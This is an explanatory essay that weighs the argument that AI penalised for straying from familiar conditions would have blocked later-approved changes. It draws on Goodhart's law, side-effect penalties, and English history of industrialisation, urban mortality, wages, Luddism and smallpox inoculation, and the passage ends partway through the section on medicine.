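# Past technological transformations that were approved in hindsight, and what they imply for AI limited to familiar outcomes

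## What is the argument from past transformations?

The argument from past transformations is an objection to a family of AI safety measures that would penalise a system for pushing the world far from states people already know. Industrialisation, the growth of cities, modern medicine and the fall in births all pushed the world very far from what people knew at the time, and people today are widely said to be glad of these changes. According to the objection, a powerful AI system built with such a penalty in 1750 would have prevented much of what later generations value.

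*Familiar conditions* are the states of the world that people at a given time have lived in and hold settled judgments about. An English villager of 1750 had settled judgments about bad harvests and smallpox, but none about hospitals with antibiotics or night shifts in a cotton mill. *Later approval* is the judgment of people living after a change that it was better for it to have happened.

### Why keep an AI near familiar conditions?

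The case for caution starts from the fact that nobody can write down everything people want. Designers therefore give a system a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as test scores for learning. A proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimises it strongly. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control.

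Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens. In their model, each possible state s of the world has a true value G(s) and a proxy score M(s). A decision-maker who cannot see G picks a threshold c and allows only states where M(s) is at least c. Raising c means optimising harder. The mildest problem is noise. Part of a very high score is usually luck, so the state's true value falls short of its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. The team would play worse than its coach expected, but it would probably still beat a team picked at random.

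The "extremal" case is worse, and it is the relevant one here. People learn how a proxy relates to a goal from ordinary states, because those are the ones that occur. If ordinary states could reach the highest proxy scores, people would already have seen those scores. A high enough threshold therefore leaves only rare or entirely new states, where the learned relation may not hold.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to this failure. In the first, designers rely on a simplification that was harmless in the observed range. Suppose the true value of having x units of something is x − x²/100, and the designers, who have only seen x between 0 and 10, adopt the proxy M = x. At x = 10 the proxy is 10 and the true value is 9, an error few would notice. The true value peaks at 25 when x is 50, then falls to zero at x = 100 and to −200 at x = 200, where the proxy is 200. In the second route,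 a relation that was exactly right in one region changes in another. Their example is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

The damage to expect from optimising a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error term and examines the top scores. With normally distributed errors, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, then among the top scores a higher proxy goes with a *lower* true value. Strong optimisation of a proxy is therefore not always ruinous, but it is hard to see how anyone could know the tail of the errors in states that nobody has observed.

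The essayist Scott Alexander applied the same idea to morality. Arm strength and grip strength are correlated, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. The ingredients of happiness can also diverge. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest when surveys ask about positive emotion. People learn the word "happy" from clear cases in which all its ingredients coincide, and those cases don't settle which ingredient should count when the ingredients diverge.

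According to Alexander, moral views have the same structure. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by rules all praise charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But utilitarianism taken to its limit might recommend converting all available matter into nervous tissue that feels euphoria, which a religious believer would find abominable. Alexander compared this to railway lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the map. The same conflict arises within individuals, since someone who judges by several principles will recoil from a world that perfectly satisfies one of them and violates the rest.

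Alexander doubted that the strength comparison was quite right, because the man with the best grip is still strong by any measure, while the best world under one morality may be among the worst under another. Alexander also conceded that the worry is less persuasive to people who think moral truth does not depend on human concepts of it.

A powerful optimiser tends towards extreme states, where its proxy is least reliable and people no longer agree on what a good result is. Both problems make it attractive to keep an AI close to familiar conditions. One way to do this is with a *distance penalty*, a term in the AI's objective that lowers an outcome's score the further it lies from a reference state or behaviour. The *baseline* is the state or course of events against which the penalty measures change.

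*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) explains that the present state is an appealing baseline because people have been acting in it, so it already reflects much of what they want. In the paper's example, an owner sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase standing in the way. A penalty on departures from the starting state is enough to make the robot walk around the vase. However, the paper also points out that such penalties count wanted side effects as well as unwanted ones. The historical objection applies this point to a whole civilisation, where the same penalty would have counted against technological transformations that people later approved of.

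### How far did England move?

England has the longest detailed population record of any country, so it is the natural place to study how different a society can become from the one its members knew.

| Measure | About 1750 | Recent | Range in earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, years | 36.6 | 80.0 for males, 83.8 for females (2025, provisional) | roughly 30 to 40 (1551 to 1841) |
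| Births per woman | 4 to 5 | 1.49 (2022, England and Wales) | under 4 to nearly 6 (before 1750) |
| Share of people living in towns | about 18% | over 80% (2011) | 6% in 1600, rising to 18% in 1750 |
| Income per head, recent level = 100 | under 10 | 100 | no agreed range |

The life expectancy figure for 1751 is the historian Peter Laslett's estimate, as reproduced in Thornber's *The Population of England from 1691 to 1871*. The recent figures come from *What is happening to life expectancy in England?*, published by the health charity The King's Fund in 2018 and updated in July 2026. Historians differ a little over the older range. *What was the size of the English population before the first census* (Oeppen, 2024) puts it at 30 to 40 years, while *Three score and ten?* (Davenport and Oeppen, 2024) gives 35 to 40 for the years 1600 to 1800. Laslett's figure for 1721 is only 32.5, so the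 wider range looks safer. The modern averages are at least 40 years above the top of that range.

The change in births is less straightforward. In *Reconsidering the drivers of population change*, Reid and Davenport (2025) report that the average before 1750 moved between fewer than four children per woman and nearly six. In *Why was high family size in the British past so low?*, Reid (2024) gives four to five and says the British average never passed five. An older estimate supports the higher figure but dates it later. In *Population Growth*, Wrigley (1985) found that the number of daughters per woman rose from slightly over two to almost three between 1680 and 1820, which implies about six children in all by the end. The modern figure, from *Changing fertility and timing of motherhood in England and Wales* (Jaadla, Reid and Garrett, 2024), is far below all of these estimates. But births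 rose before they fell. In the table that Thornber reproduces, English births increased from 33.8 per 1,000 people in 1751 to 39.5 in 1811, then slipped back to 33.9 by 1871. The decisive fall began only in the 1870s.

The share of people living in towns depends on how large a settlement must be to count as a town. Campop (2024), the Cambridge research group behind most of these population series, uses a minimum town size to divide England's population since 1550 into urban and rural. The urban share trebled between 1600 and 1750, so people were already moving into towns well before the factories.

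Income per head is the least reliable row in the table, and only its order of magnitude can be trusted. Nobody measured national income in 1750, so some economic historians estimate it from wages and prices and others from the output of farms and workshops. They still disagree about the earlier centuries. The timing is more certain, and Reid and Davenport find that output clearly grew faster than population only after the 1830s, long after the first mills.

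The number of births per woman in 1700, a century before the first census, can be estimated from the baptisms, marriages and burials that the Church of England had registered since 1538. Volunteers counted the entries month by month. As Oeppen describes, the Cambridge researchers kept 404 parishes with good registers, about 4% of the total, which yielded 3.7 million events. The parishes were not a random sample, since large ones were over-represented and London was missing. The researchers therefore reweighted the counts, added London, and corrected for babies who died before baptism and for Protestants outside the established church.

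Researchers used two methods to turn the counts into rates. Back projection starts from a later census with reliable ages and works backwards through the births and deaths to estimate the size and age structure of the population at earlier dates. Family reconstitution links the baptism, marriage and burial records of named individuals to rebuild whole families. The two methods give very similar life expectancies. The researchers also tried their estimation method on Sweden, which has early censuses to check against, and the results matched those censuses from 1751 onwards. The averages are still estimates, but no plausible error in them could eliminate a gap of 40 years.

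People in 1750 knew old people, even though the average lifespan was low. Davenport and Oeppen note that the most common age of death for adults was around 70. Infant and child deaths pulled the average down. At the death rates of 1841, more than a quarter of babies died before the age of five, yet 38% lived to 60. A parishioner of 1750 therefore knew what a long life was like, but had never seen a parish where almost every child went on to have one. Whether such a society is far outside familiar conditions depends on whether one looks at individual lives or at the pattern of lifespans across the whole society, and a designer who writes a distance penalty has to choose between them.

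### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Industrialisation, the growth of cities, modern medicine and the fall in births carried people far outside familiar conditions.
2. People alive when these changes began could not evaluate where they would lead.
3. Later generations approve of the changes.
4. A distance penalty, built into a system with real power over events, would have blocked the changes.
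5. So a distance penalty built into powerful AI today risks forgoing gains of comparable size.

The economist Robin Hanson made the boldest version of the historical part of the argument in 2023, during the public alarm over ChatGPT. Hanson argued that if people had understood the changes that were coming, most would probably have voted against most of them. If long-run change has been good overall, that is partly because most people didn't foresee it. Hanson's example of the opposite case is nuclear power. Some fifty years earlier, the public thought it could vividly foresee a nuclear future, and in effect voted against it. Hanson feared that language models were giving people another such view of the future, and that voters might stop this change, then the next one, until progress ended.

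The evidence for this is thin. It consists of hypothetical votes and Hanson's experience, over four decades around futurists, that audiences grow uneasy when someone describes a distant future in plausible detail. The nuclear case shows that people can reject a future they think they see, but not whether they were wrong to reject it. Hanson was also less sure of the record than the argument requires. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette that April, Hanson wrote that people have benefited from change so far, "but maybe we just got lucky", and that it might be worth considering a central power that permits only widely approved changes.

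Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives a more optimistic version of the argument in the essay *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024). The essay ends with the example of lamplighters, who lit street lamps by hand. Altman writes that many of today's jobs would have looked like a waste of time to people a few hundred years ago, but "nobody is looking back at ..." He adds that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable, and that the world a hundred years from now should seem just as unimaginable to people today.

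Hanson and Altman disagree about how people of the past would have judged the modern world, although they are often read as allies. In Hanson's account, ancestors who are shown the future vote against it, while Altman's lamplighter is amazed by its riches. The difference matters for AI design. If Altman is right, a system could have won the consent of people in 1750 by describing the modern world to them. If Hanson is right, that description would have made them more opposed. Neither was writing about distance penalties. Hanson was arguing against a pause in AI research, and Altman was making a case for optimism. Applying their history to the design of an AI's objective goes beyond what they said and requires premise 4, which neither defends.

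### Where the disputes lie

The least controversial premise is that the changes went beyond familiar conditions. This is hard to deny for life expectancy, but the premise is weaker for towns, which had been growing for generations, and for births, which at first rose.

Whether contemporaries could evaluate these transformations is much more disputed. "Could not evaluate" may mean that they could not predict the outcome, or that they could not have assessed it even with an accurate description. The first is easy to believe of almost anyone in 1750. The argument needs something closer to the second, because if people had lacked only a prediction, an accurate forecast would have solved the problem.

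The most direct criticism of the argument targets its claim that people later approved of past transformations. *Where Sam Altman Gets It Terribly Wrong*, a reply by a writer on working life, objects that no known research asks today's workers whether they would rather be lamplighters, and cites a 2014 Deloitte study in which 87.7% of people lacked passion for their work. The complaint about missing evidence is fair, but it does not show that workers would rather be lamplighters, because people can dislike their office jobs and still not want that one. Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* objects instead that the lamplighter already lived amid unimaginable prosperity but had no access to it. An average gain may leave out many people, and a survey cannot include those who have died. Among the dead are the *transition generations*, who lived during a transformation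 and went through its hardships before most of its benefits arrived.

Premise 4 depends on the penalty's weight and baseline, which the historical story leaves open. A penalty lowers a score without forbidding anything, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. In one of the test environments that Shah and colleagues built, a toy train needs a fresh battery to keep running. Robots under two kinds of penalty delivered the battery only if the penalty was small and their instructions rewarded a running train. When the instructions left the train out, they let it stop. The choice of baseline matters as much as the weight. According to the King's Fund, life expectancy rose by nearly three years per decade over the century to 2010–12. If the baseline were reset every year, each rise would be less than four months, which even a strict penalty might allow, but the total departure from a baseline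 fixed in 1750 would be enormous.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the numbered list leaves out. One is that approval in hindsight is good evidence that a change was good, rather than just evidence that people grow attached to the world they are born into. The other is that changes caused by AI would resemble the four historical cases closely enough for those cases to be evidence about AI. Someone who denies either assumption could accept every premise about England and still reject the advice about AI.

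## What did industrialisation and city growth do to those who lived through them?

People who call industrialisation a success usually have its eventual results in mind. The people who lived through the transition mainly experienced its early stages, and historians still disagree about how well they lived. Econlib's encyclopedia article *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* describes this as the oldest dispute about the period. The dispute matters here because later generations can approve of a change that was bad for the people who went through it.

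### How coal and machines raised output

Before steam, nearly all mechanical work depended on muscle, wind or running water. Steam engines did that work by burning coal, at first pumping water out of mines and later driving spinning machines, looms and locomotives. One engine could power a whole building of machines, so owners could profit by gathering workers around it in a factory. Because steam mills didn't need a fast river as water mills did, owners could build them anywhere coal could be delivered, and they increasingly chose towns. Workers followed because towns had the new jobs and paid better than farms.

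Britain took up these machines early partly because its wages were high and its coal was cheap. A machine that used more coal and less labour therefore saved a British owner more money than it would have saved an owner elsewhere. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that businesses adopted inventions when and where it was profitable, and the essay *what if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came* explains his argument for general readers.

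Steam power was slow to affect the whole economy. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) estimates that steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after James Watt patented his engine. Early engines wasted coal, and more efficient high-pressure engines became widespread only after 1850. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4% of workers.

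### Did wages keep up with output?

Friedrich Engels, who later wrote the *Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, argued in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found a good deal of truth in this. Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but wages adjusted for the cost of living rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, adjusted wages grew by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

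Allen explains the pause with a model of the economy. New machines made capital more productive, so businesses wanted more of it, and the yearly return on it rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. In the model, only property owners save, and their growing profits paid for new mills and railways. Wages caught up once there was enough capital to match the new technology. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many extra workers.

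Allen concludes that wages could not have risen in step with output in the early decades, because owners would then have had too little to invest. This conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that investment came mainly from owners' savings. If workers or the state could have funded more of it, Britain might have industrialised without the pause in wage growth.

Other historians have produced very different wage figures. Allen's 12% came from Charles Feinstein's series. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark is more optimistic. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, worked from the wages of building workers, and a later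 series of Clark's shows large gains. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's estimate lies in between. Crafts collects all these figures:

| Wage series | Growth in real wages, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Much of the gap between Feinstein's and Clark's estimates comes from their price indices. A real wage is a money wage divided by a price index, and the index depends on which goods the historian includes, how much weight each one gets and which records supply the prices. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen compared the two indices and built a new one from the best parts of each, which was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen adds that even with Clark's index, wage growth pauses, though the pause is milder. Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates differ because they start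 from the pay of workers hired by the year, whereas older series start from a day's wage and rely on an assumed number of working days.

Crafts disputes the idea of a long pause by lowering the estimate of output growth. Allen's figure of 46% should have been 39% by Allen's own method, and newer estimates of national income give 38.4%. By 1820, fifty years after Crafts's starting date, output per worker had risen by only 15.9% and real wages by 11.6%. On these figures, there was little extra output that owners could have kept from workers.

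Crafts also distinguishes two ways of adjusting wages for prices. Dividing money wages by the cost of living shows what workers could buy. Dividing them by the price of everything the country produced shows how wages compared with the value of what workers made. The two measures diverged because factory goods such as cotton cloth became much cheaper and Britain exported a lot of them, while working families spent most of their money on food and rent. The second measure is the right one for working out labour's share of national income:

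labour's share = (w × L) / (p × Y) = (w / p) / (Y / L)

Here w is the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price of output and Y the quantity of output. Allen had to use the cost of living in place of p because nobody had yet compiled a yearly price series for national output. With such a series, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen had found that it fell to 44.4%. The share going to profits also rose, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but the factory owners' gain came out of the landlords' share.

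Crafts's correction does more to clear the factory owners of blame than to make workers' lives look better. By Crafts's own figures, what a family could buy with its wages grew by about a ninth in half a century. Someone who started work in 1770 would have been old or dead before the large gains came. In the best-known optimistic study of the period, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson found in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, but UMass Dartmouth's *The Standard of Living Debate and the British Industrial Revolution* (2016) notes that these gains also came only after a long period of stagnation.

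However, a comparison with 1770 may understate what industry did for these workers. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could have absorbed without wages falling. Crafts calculates that this growth would have cut real wages by about 25% in the earlier economy, so even a small rise was a good result. The calculation assumes that the population would have grown just as fast without industry, which nobody can check.

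### Hours, children and height

A wage series can rise simply because people work more. A labourer who earns 12% more by working 20% more hours earns about 7% less per hour. Hans-Joachim Voth collected witness statements from London's main criminal court that mentioned what people were doing at a given hour, and concluded that the working year grew much longer between the mid-eighteenth century and 1830. Workers lost many saints' days and the informal Monday holiday that some trades had kept. Allen did not adjust for the longer working year, and accepts that some of the measured rise in productivity may reflect harder work.

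Whether the extra hours count as a harm depends on why people worked them. The historian Jan de Vries argues that many families chose to work more because there were new things to buy. That is plausible for a household saving up for a clock or a tea set, but less so for a mill hand whose employer set the hours.

Children had even less choice. In a 2010 book, Humphries drew on more than 600 autobiographies by working men and found that child labour increased between about 1790 and 1850. Two of the causes were mechanisation and the loss of fathers, since a mother without a husband's wage often depended on her children's earnings. The autobiographies leave out anyone who died young or never learned to write, so they probably understate the harm.

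Historians also use height as evidence of hardship, because children who eat badly or are often ill tend to become shorter adults. Height also doesn't depend on a price index. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory studied the records of British military recruits and found that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born just before them. But the British army relied on volunteers, and Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz have pointed out that taller and healthier men have less reason to enlist when civilian jobs improve. Recruits can therefore get shorter even if the population does not, so their heights are consistent with worsening childhood conditions but can't prove them.

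### How deadly were the industrial towns?

The most famous figures on industrial towns come from the reformer Edwin Chadwick's 1842 report on sanitary conditions. It gave the average age at death among labourers as 17 in Manchester and 38 in the rural county of Rutland. Among gentlemen and professional people, the average was 38 in Manchester and 52 in Rutland. The comparison remains influential, and *Updating Edwin Chadwick's seminal work on geographical inequalities by occupation*, by Green, Dorling and Mitchell, marked the report's 175th anniversary with modern figures.

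Readers often mistake Chadwick's average ages at death for life expectancy. The Peel Web, a history site, presents them as evidence that life expectancy fell, and *From King Cholera to the 'c' word* (Bambra, 2023) calls the 38 and 52 "average life expectancies". But the average age at death also depends on how many young people are in the population. Suppose that in two towns 40 of every 100 babies die at age one and the other 60 die at age 60. Life expectancy at birth is about 36 years in both. In the first town the number of births each year never changes, so the average age at death is also 36. In the second, yearly births have tripled over sixty years. For every 60 people who now die at 60, 120 babies die at one, so the average age at death is under 21, even though the risk of dying at each age is the same as in the first town. Manchester had grown very fast and had many young families,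 so Chadwick's method made it look worse than it was.

Life expectancy in large towns was very low in the 1830s and 1840s. The standard pessimistic estimates, from Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney's *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (2012, reprinting a 1998 article), are 29 to 30 years in towns of more than 100,000 people, and 25.3 in Manchester and 25.7 in Liverpool around 1841. Szreter blamed local politics in fast-growing towns, where ratepayers wanted low taxes and councils neglected housing and sanitation.

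Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, accepts that these towns were deadly but disputes that those two decades were a special crisis. The Liverpool figure was based on a single year's deaths. The Manchester figure excluded the more rural parts of the district, which the figures for later decades include. Using seven years of deaths and consistent boundaries, Davenport calculates life expectancies of 27 years for Liverpool and 28 for Manchester in 1838–44. The average for seven large towns was 33 years both in that period and in the 1860s. No comparable records exist for large English towns before 1838, so an earlier fall remains possible.

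Deaths among children aged one to four rose around the 1830s, but they also rose in country parishes and rural Sweden. Davenport attributes much of the increase to scarlet fever, which seems to have become more dangerous for biological reasons. Szreter and Mooney objected that the places and dates did not fit, and that Davenport had calculated life expectancy differently. In *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, Davenport repeated the calculation with their method and again found no dramatic fall in life expectancy. Liverpool and Manchester were not typical industrial towns. *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* notes that both had large numbers of Irish migrants, who were often destitute.

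Town life was also dangerous before factories. Davenport reports that in the mid-eighteenth century 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies in London died before their first birthday, compared with about 180 in the country as a whole. By 1850 infant mortality in Liverpool and Manchester was no higher than it had been in small market towns a century earlier. Towns had become safer, but far more people lived in them, and by 1851 more than half the population of England and Wales lived in settlements of at least 2,500 people. National life expectancy levelled off from about 1820 until the 1870s, probably in part because so many people had moved to less healthy places.

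### Does moving to a town show consent?

People kept moving to towns despite the danger, perhaps because they judged the wages to be worth the risk. Williamson tried to measure this in a 1981 article on urban "disamenities", meaning drawbacks such as smoke, crowding and disease. If workers can move freely, employers in an unpleasant town have to pay more to attract them. He therefore compared wages in healthier and less healthy towns, after allowing for living costs, to estimate how much extra pay workers needed. He concluded that the amount was too small to cancel the rise in real wages.

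There is some evidence that these moves were voluntary. Allen notes that poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside, and disagrees with Marx's view that enclosure, the conversion of shared land into private farms, had driven workers off the land. But the many refugees from the Irish famine who came to Liverpool in 1846 and 1847 had hardly any choice.

Williamson's method also works only if workers knew the risks, and in the 1830s even doctors did not know how cholera spread. A small wage premium may show how badly people needed money rather than how little they minded the conditions. It also reflects the preferences of those most willing to move, not of those who stayed away because they dreaded the town. By about 1800, according to Davenport, British cities could grow through births alone, so many of their inhabitants had never decided to live there.

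Migration to cities is hardest to interpret as consent in the case of children. In central Liverpool between 1838 and 1844, 236 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year, and 301 of every 1,000 who survived that year died before they were five. At these rates, almost half of the children died before their fifth birthday, though the true share was probably a little lower because some births went unregistered. Parents may have weighed this risk against hunger elsewhere, but the children bore most of it, and we can't infer from wage premiums what they would have accepted.

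Migration is decent evidence that many adults preferred the town to the alternative they had, but weak evidence that they approved of the wider transformation. A farm labourer could choose between Manchester and a village, but not whether Britain industrialised or whether Manchester built sewers before it grew.

### How cities became healthier

Life expectancy in Davenport's seven towns began to climb in the 1870s and reached 39 years in the 1890s. British towns caught up with the countryside in the 1930s and have been healthier than it since. London had built a large sewer network by the mid-1870s, and the Public Health Act of 1875 gave local authorities across England duties over drainage and water. But part of the early improvement had little to do with sanitation. Scarlet fever caused 14.8% of deaths at ages one to four in the 1860s and 3.6% in the 1880s, apparently because the disease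 became milder.

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of clean water comes from the United States, where cities began to filter and chlorinate their water at different dates. In a 2005 paper, David Cutler and Grant Miller compared death rates before and after these changes. They credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in total mortality in major American cities in the early twentieth century, and about three quarters of the fall in infant mortality. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees reexamined the question in 2022, studying water treatment, sewage treatment and rules on clean milk in 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. They found that none of these measures contributed substantially to the decline in total or infant mortality.

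The first result suggests that engineers could remove the city's dangers fairly quickly once a council agreed to pay. The second suggests that much of the improvement came from several slower changes, perhaps including better food and housing. In either case, improvement came long after the first great wave of urban growth. According to the United Nations' urbanisation report for 2025, 45% of the world's people live in cities and another 36% in towns. Most people who now say they like city life have never lived in a city where a third of toddlers died.

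### What did the machine breakers want?

Some people who lived through industrialisation protested at the time. The Luddites, named after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, smashed machines in the English Midlands and the North between 1811 and 1816. The Luddites among Nottinghamshire's stocking makers came from a trade that had used knitting frames for generations, although their name now stands for hatred of technology. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods, hired people without an apprenticeship and cut pay rates. They often spared the frames of employers who kept to the customary terms. Trade unions were illegal then, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called the Luddites' methods "collective bargaining by riot".

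The cloth finishers of Yorkshire were closer to the popular image, because they opposed the finishing machines themselves, which threatened to make their skill worthless. Before they turned to violence, they petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws against one of these machines, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809 and made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812.

Handloom weavers show how quickly a trade's fortunes could reverse. The spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, made yarn cheap and sharply raised demand for weavers. According to Crafts, their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, and their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. A weaver asked in 1805 might well have approved of the new machines. But the power loom then mechanised weaving as well. By 1830 pay was back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left.

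In the "Captain Swing" riots, which began in 1830, farm workers destroyed threshing machines and demanded higher wages. Threshing grain by hand had given them paid work through the winter, and the machines replaced that work.

None of this shows that people in general opposed industrialisation. Crafts points out that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of the total in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, and people with new opportunities do not riot. The protests do show that some of those who lost most had specific and reasonable demands about pay and winter work. The government could have met many of these demands without stopping the machines, but it sent soldiers instead.

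### Is the period a reassuring precedent for AI?

In the 2020s this history became part of the argument about AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", one that will change society in roughly the way earlier technologies did. Many people find that comforting. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that industry and agriculture were good in the long run but argues that each harmed the vast majority of the people it immediately affected, industry for about a century and farming for ten thousand years.

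To look beyond those two examples, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. Its list added writing, metalworking, and electricity and computers (counted as one). Asked a neutral question about their early effects, ChatGPT listed only benefits. The author then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most people at first, and ChatGPT supplied one. The post discloses all this and calls the second question leading, but a case that a chatbot makes on request adds little to the evidence.

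The post is also too pessimistic about Britain in places. It says that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, which can't be right if textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of workers in 1851. Its claim that mortality shot up in the middle of the century is true of young children, but national life expectancy was roughly flat, and scarlet fever killed children in villages too. The wage series show small gains for most workers and disaster for particular trades, rather than a majority becoming poorer. One reader replied that large cities had been deadly since Roman times and that child labour was an old practice, so it is unclear how much of the suffering was new.

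The author makes an exception for technologies such as modern sanitation, vaccines, refrigerators and washing machines, which helped people almost at once. The author suggests that these do good directly, whereas technologies that reorganise production tend to strengthen people who already have power. If so, asking which kind of technology AI resembles may be more useful than averaging across the whole historical record. If AI far beyond human ability arrives and people in 2040 agree that the outcome was at least moderately good, the author puts the odds at two to one that they will also agree there was a period when AI was clearly doing more harm than good.

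In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), Atkinson, who writes for a Washington think tank that favours innovation, calls the story of a fifty-year wait contested at best and possibly just wrong. Atkinson argues that labour's share of income changed little, that productivity grew slowly, and that war debts and bad harvests held wages down. This is evidence against the charge that capitalists took all the gains, but it does not show that workers were doing well. Atkinson writes that there was not enough new output for workers or owners to capture, which concedes that workers had to wait. One of the studies Atkinson cites reports big gains only after 1820, half a century into industrialisation.

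Crafts draws the narrower lesson that steam was too slow to be a historical case of technology rapidly raising output at workers' expense. This removes one reason for alarm about AI, but also some of the reassurance, because a country that changes over eighty years has time to train its weavers' children for other work. If AI changes work much faster than steam did, we can learn little from the British record about how people will cope.

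The implications for AI also depend on whether the hardship was avoidable. In Allen's model, the pause in wage growth was part of the growth process, and a similar investment boom could bring a similar pause. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, puts more weight on choice. New technology displaces some workers and creates tasks for others, and the balance depends partly on what people decide to build. Governments today also have economic tools that nobody had in 1811, if they are willing to use them. On this view, the hardship of the mill towns was partly a failure of policy, and it is better evidence of what happens when nobody with power has to limit the damage than of how much harm a new technology must cause.

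## How did medicine and smaller families become accepted?

Workers had little say in whether Britain industrialised, but patients and couples could often decide for themselves whether to accept new treatments or have fewer children. Both changes still met resistance. Some objections were predictions that evidence could test, such as the claim that a drug would kill patients. Others were value judgments that no experiment could refute, such as the belief that people ought not to interfere with conception.

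The distinction matters for the argument from past transformations because an opponent whose prediction failed might have approved of the change after seeing the facts, but where values shifted, the people who approved later were judging by a different standard.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed between one in four and one in eighteen of those who caught it, depending on the place and period, according to *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*. Most people caught it before adulthood, and survivors were immune for life. Inoculators made use of this immunity by putting matter from a smallpox sore into a healthy person's skin, which usually caused a milder case. People in China and the Ottoman Empire had long used the method before Lady Mary Wortley Montagu saw it in Constantinople and campaigned for it in England in the 1720s.

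James Jurin, who edited the Royal Society's journal, published a paper in 1722 with tables comparing deaths after inoculation with deaths from natural smallpox. *The prevention and eradication of smallpox* treats this paper as particularly important. Natural smallpox killed about one patient in six, and inoculation in those years killed about one in 50. Practitioners preferred healthy patients, which made inoculation look safer than it was, but this could hardly explain an eightfold gap.

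The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli took the comparison further in 1760. He assumed that each year smallpox infected one in eight of the people who had never had it and killed one in eight of those infected. Removing the disease would then raise life expectancy at birth from about 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. If inoculation killed one person in 200, the gain would shrink by less than two months. Jean d'Alembert, another mathematician, accepted that inoculation was useful but rejected the reasoning. Inoculation could kill within a few weeks, while most of the extra life came decades later, and d'Alembert saw no reason why a parent should weigh one against the other using average lifespan. The two men disagreed about how to value a risk, which better data could not have settled.

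The most serious objection to inoculation was that an inoculated person could infect others with full-strength smallpox. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, a letter of 1811, describes a child whose inoculation had led to 17 infections and eight deaths. In Boston, the physician William Douglass blamed inoculation for the speed of the 1721 epidemic, and *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox* revived the charge ninety years later. Smallpox's share of deaths also rose over the eighteenth century, from 74 to 95 in every 1,000 according to *Medical and Physical Intelligence*. That notice blamed the rise on the poor for failing to seek inoculation, but the figures fit equally well with Douglass's explanation that inoculation spread the disease.

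This objection lapsed without being refuted, because Edward Jenner found a safer method in 1796, using cowpox, a mild disease that protected people against smallpox without spreading it. The *Report from the Committee of the House of Commons* on Jenner's discovery includes the records of John Addington, a surgeon who had vaccinated 81 people since 1799. Addington deliberately exposed about a third of them to smallpox, and none caught it. Parliament banned the older inoculation in 1840.

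In 1853 Parliament made vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales, and later extended the requirement to children up to 14. Parents who refused faced fines. In March 1885, with thousands of prosecutions pending in Leicester, protesters marched through the town with a child's coffin and an effigy of Jenner. Contemporary estimates put the crowd at 80,000 to 100,000.

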